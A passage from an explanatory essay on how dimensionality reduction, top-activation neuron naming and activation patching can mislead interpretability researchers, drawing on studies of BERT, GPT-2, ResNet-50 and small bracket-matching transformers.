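$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the points and *ρ*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, even if it is very far away. UMAP does not make the weights of all pairs add up to 1. It treats every pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whether the two are neighbours, and penalises wrong answers in both directions. In practice, the program pulls linked points together and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others, which makes it fast on large datasets. A further setting controls how tightly points may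 pack together on the map.

### Cluster size, gaps and shape

Suppose the data contain two distant clusters with the same arrangement of points, but one is ten times as wide as the other. In the wide cluster, t-SNE makes every *σ*ᵢ ten times as large to reach the same perplexity. The ratio of distance to *σ*ᵢ is then the same in both clusters, and so are the probabilities, so t-SNE draws the clusters at about the same size. UMAP has the same problem, since *d*, *ρ* and *σ* all grow tenfold. The size of a cluster on the map therefore doesn't show how varied its members are.

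The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. With *σ*ᵢ = 1, a neighbour at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.61 before normalisation. A point in another cluster gets about 10⁻²² at a distance of 10 and 10⁻⁸⁷ at a distance of 20. Both are practically zero, so doubling the distance to the other cluster hardly changes the weights used to fit the map. The clusters' relative positions in the map then depend largely on their starting positions and on the repulsion between them.

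A flat map can distort shapes even when the method aims to preserve every distance. For example, four data points can all be equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. But among any four points in a plane, some three form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the longest distance on the map must be at least √2 ≈ 1.41 times the shortest. The ten strokes that shared no pixels had 45 equal distances, which no flat map can reproduce. With a low perplexity, t-SNE can also break a single round cloud of random points into clumps, because only a few accidental neighbours pull on each point.

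Comparing each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data with its ten nearest on the map measures some of this distortion. If the map placed 1,001 points at random, the two lists would share 1% of their members on average. A score of 40% would be far better than chance, but on average six of a point's ten nearest neighbours on the map would still not be among its ten nearest in the data. The score doesn't measure cluster sizes or the gaps between clusters, and checking those requires comparing the distances themselves.

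Rerunning t-SNE with different random starts and perplexities helps check whether gaps and clumps are real, because accidental ones tend to change. It does not help with cluster sizes, which t-SNE evens out in every run, so those have to be measured in the original dimensions.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made a UMAP map of 624,712 sentences from four text collections. BERT, an early language model from Google, had represented each sentence as 768 numbers. The collections formed distinct clusters on the map. The researchers then trained a classifier with flat boundaries on all 768 numbers, and it could easily tell most of the collections apart. The separation therefore exists in the full data as well as on the map, but the classifier does not confirm the sizes or spacing of the clusters.

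Current work still needs such checks. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell exploding stars and other real changes in the sky from faults in the images. They conclude from plots of its latent space that the network identifies subclasses among the faults. They call interpretability analyses "primarily qualitative" and separately measure how reliable the network's stated uncertainty is. Those measurements test the network's predictions, but testing the subclasses would require showing that they are also separate in the original dimensions.

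### Smooth curves from random steps

PCA projects data onto the directions of greatest variance. It has no random start, so repeating it gives the same picture, but that picture can still suggest structure that the data lack. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction.

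In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two random steps are almost at right angles. If each step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance between the positions after *s* and *t* steps about |*t* − *s*|. This holds whichever directions the steps took. PCA depends only on the distances between points, so it draws practically the same picture of every such walk. After *t* of *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to

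$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component therefore has 61% of the variance and the second has 15%, so two dimensions keep about three quarters of the variance of a path through thousands of dimensions. Since cos 2*a* = 2cos² *a* − 1, the plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves for the first few components differed from the formula by less than the width of a printed line in most places.

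Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied PCA of random walks because researchers use PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training. Earlier work had noted that two components contain most of the variance in such paths, but the same is true of a random walk. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and recorded 1,500 steps each from the beginning, middle and end of training. The plots from the middle showed smooth curves that strongly resembled those of random walks. However, the first component held more variance than it would in a random walk, so the weights were also drifting in a consistent direction. Only the comparison with a random walk shows that the drift is a finding about the network and the smooth curve is not.

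PCA can also mislead when activations have a natural order, such as those for successive character counts in a line of text. It would produce a smooth curve even if the average activations shifted a little in a new random direction with each extra character. The main evidence that language models use a curve to count characters is therefore the interventions that disrupted line breaking, not the shape of the curve.

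### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers can also apply dimensionality reduction inside a network, replacing some of its activations with lower-dimensional versions. If the network still gives the same answers, they might conclude that these versions contain everything the network uses. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether that conclusion holds for new kinds of input.

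The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. Each network had to predict which type of bracket closes next when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. Each had two layers with one attention head per layer, and the researchers simplified the head in the second layer.

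An attention head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information moves from the earlier token to the later one. In this network, the second head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. The queries and keys had 32 numbers each. Friedman and colleagues collected them from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. In another version, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with its cluster's centre.

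With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, even when the bracket types were new. On patterns that had not occurred in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, as did the clustered version.

When the simplified head made an error, it usually attended to a position an even number of places from the right one. Matching brackets are always separated by an even number of other brackets, and one of the leading directions encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. The simplification kept that distinction but lost some of the precision with which the original represents depth. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths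 of 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

Another simplification made each token draw only on the single best-matching key. The simplified network agreed well with the original on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Someone who studied this version would have expected too much of the original network there, whereas the earlier simplification would have led them to expect too little.

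Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on about 200,000 Java functions, then tested them on other Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the queries and keys of one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16 and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original network got right. The gap in agreement between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and standard keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier. For repeated words, simplifying one head, which seems to help copy earlier text, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues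 to the right bracket.

Variance helps explain these results. Suppose a network relies equally on two directions, one with a variance of 9 in the training data and the other with a variance of 0.01. A one-dimensional summary keeps 99.9% of the variance and reproduces nearly all of the network's answers. If new data raise the second variance to 9, the same summary keeps only half of the variance. Including the new data when choosing the directions would fix this example. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some real cases, but a network may represent an important property so weakly that any summary based on variance misses it.

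Researchers can check a short description by testing it on a kind of data they did not use to make it. These experiments used small networks and simplified one part at a time, so we cannot infer from them how large the gaps would be in today's models. The weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B captures almost none of the variation that clock times add, which suggests that the problem does occur in today's models.

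### Naming a direction from one dataset

People often name a neuron or a direction by reading the inputs that give it the highest values. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how this can fail. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

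To find out how common this was, two readers examined sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some contained sentences drawn at random from a collection. The readers did not know whether a set was random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
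|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The readers found far more patterns in the top sentences than in random sentences, so the patterns were real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is no evidence that the network has a neuron dedicated to that concept. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

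Bolukbasi and colleagues say this happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood and share a topic. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest neighbourhood in a given direction is different in each.

Some directions have a meaning that extends beyond one collection. The researchers checked whether the frequency of individual words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's value increased. It did for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had the same trend in both, compared with the 3% or so we would expect if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. There is therefore some agreement, but most of the trends found in one collection did not carry over to the other.

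Researchers can check the name they give a direction by looking at several kinds of text and by also showing readers the top sentences for random directions. The names of sparse autoencoder features need the same checks. Even a name that fits every dataset describes only what activates the direction, not how the direction affects the model's output.

### Editing a direction the model does not use

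Changing a direction and watching the output seems to settle what the direction does. In a common version of this test, called patching, a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces the value along some direction with its value for another input. If the network then answers as if it had received the other input, the direction seems to carry the difference between the two. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong, and gave a network with three hidden units as an example:

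$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, but the output would change if it weren't.

We can now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two units that are not involved in the copying. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5, so the values along the direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Replacing the first value with the second adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units for an input of 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output through a path that ordinary inputs never use.

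Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model solves this task partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one MLP layer in the middle of the network contributes almost nothing. This layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect its output.

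The researchers searched automatically for a direction in this layer that would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. They did the same in the residual stream, through which all information from earlier layers has to pass at that point.

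| What they replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar, as expected if the direction carries the position of the names. (What counts as disconnected there is approximate and depends on which attention heads read the information.) In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and replacing the whole layer had a slight opposite effect. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and searched again, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Training cannot have put the position of the names into random weights, so a successful patch is poor evidence that training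 put it into this layer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, accept much of the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that directions with a disconnected part are normal, since nothing forces activations to vary only in ways that affect later layers. In the three-unit network, even the third unit, which carries the signal, has such a part. The output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, and the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a test that removes the disconnected part would count the faithful direction as illusory.

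This result depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 before patching, as the definition of patching a direction requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its connected part points the same way. Removing the disconnected part therefore does not separate good directions from bad ones in this small network, whichever length we use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since a rotation of the hidden units swaps the roles of the misleading and faithful directions. The comparison is more informative in GPT-2, because the MLP layer and the residual stream are separate parts of the network.

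Wu and colleagues also object to how Makelov and colleagues measured success. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that a model often spreads a signal over several parts, so a part that supplies half of it matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The model typically favored the right name by about 33 to 1, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect even though the model still chooses the right name.

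Both sides largely agree on where GPT-2 stores the position of the names. Wu and colleagues ran their own search and changed the model's answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They too conclude that the MLP layer holds hardly any of this information.

Wu and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to a second experiment, on facts. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would make a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and used a single pair of facts for each search. With so little data, a search can find a direction that produces the desired answer only for that pair. Wu and colleagues recommend searching with many examples and testing on others, as the experiment with names did. Testing on new examples guards against overfitting, but it would not expose the misleading direction in the three-unit network, which works for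 every pair of inputs. To detect such directions, researchers also have to patch the whole layer, remove the disconnected part of the direction, and repeat the search with random weights.

### Readable and used

The first unit in the three-unit network always equals the input. A classifier trained on that unit could recover the input without error, and a plot of one against the other would be a straight line. But setting the unit to zero would not change the network's output. So being able to read a property from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it.

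Real networks have similar cases. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, which found that neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on predictions that depended on it. The weekday circles are another example. A map coloured by weekday would show a clear order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but you couldn't tell from it that only Mistral 7B can do weekday arithmetic.

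Removing a direction from the activations is the natural way to test whether a model uses it, but the test can miss a direction that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues mention research on language models in which some normally inactive parts take over when another part stops working. If a model still gives the right answer after a researcher removes a direction, it may never have used that direction, or it may have switched to a backup. Recording the activity of later layers during the test can help distinguish the two cases.
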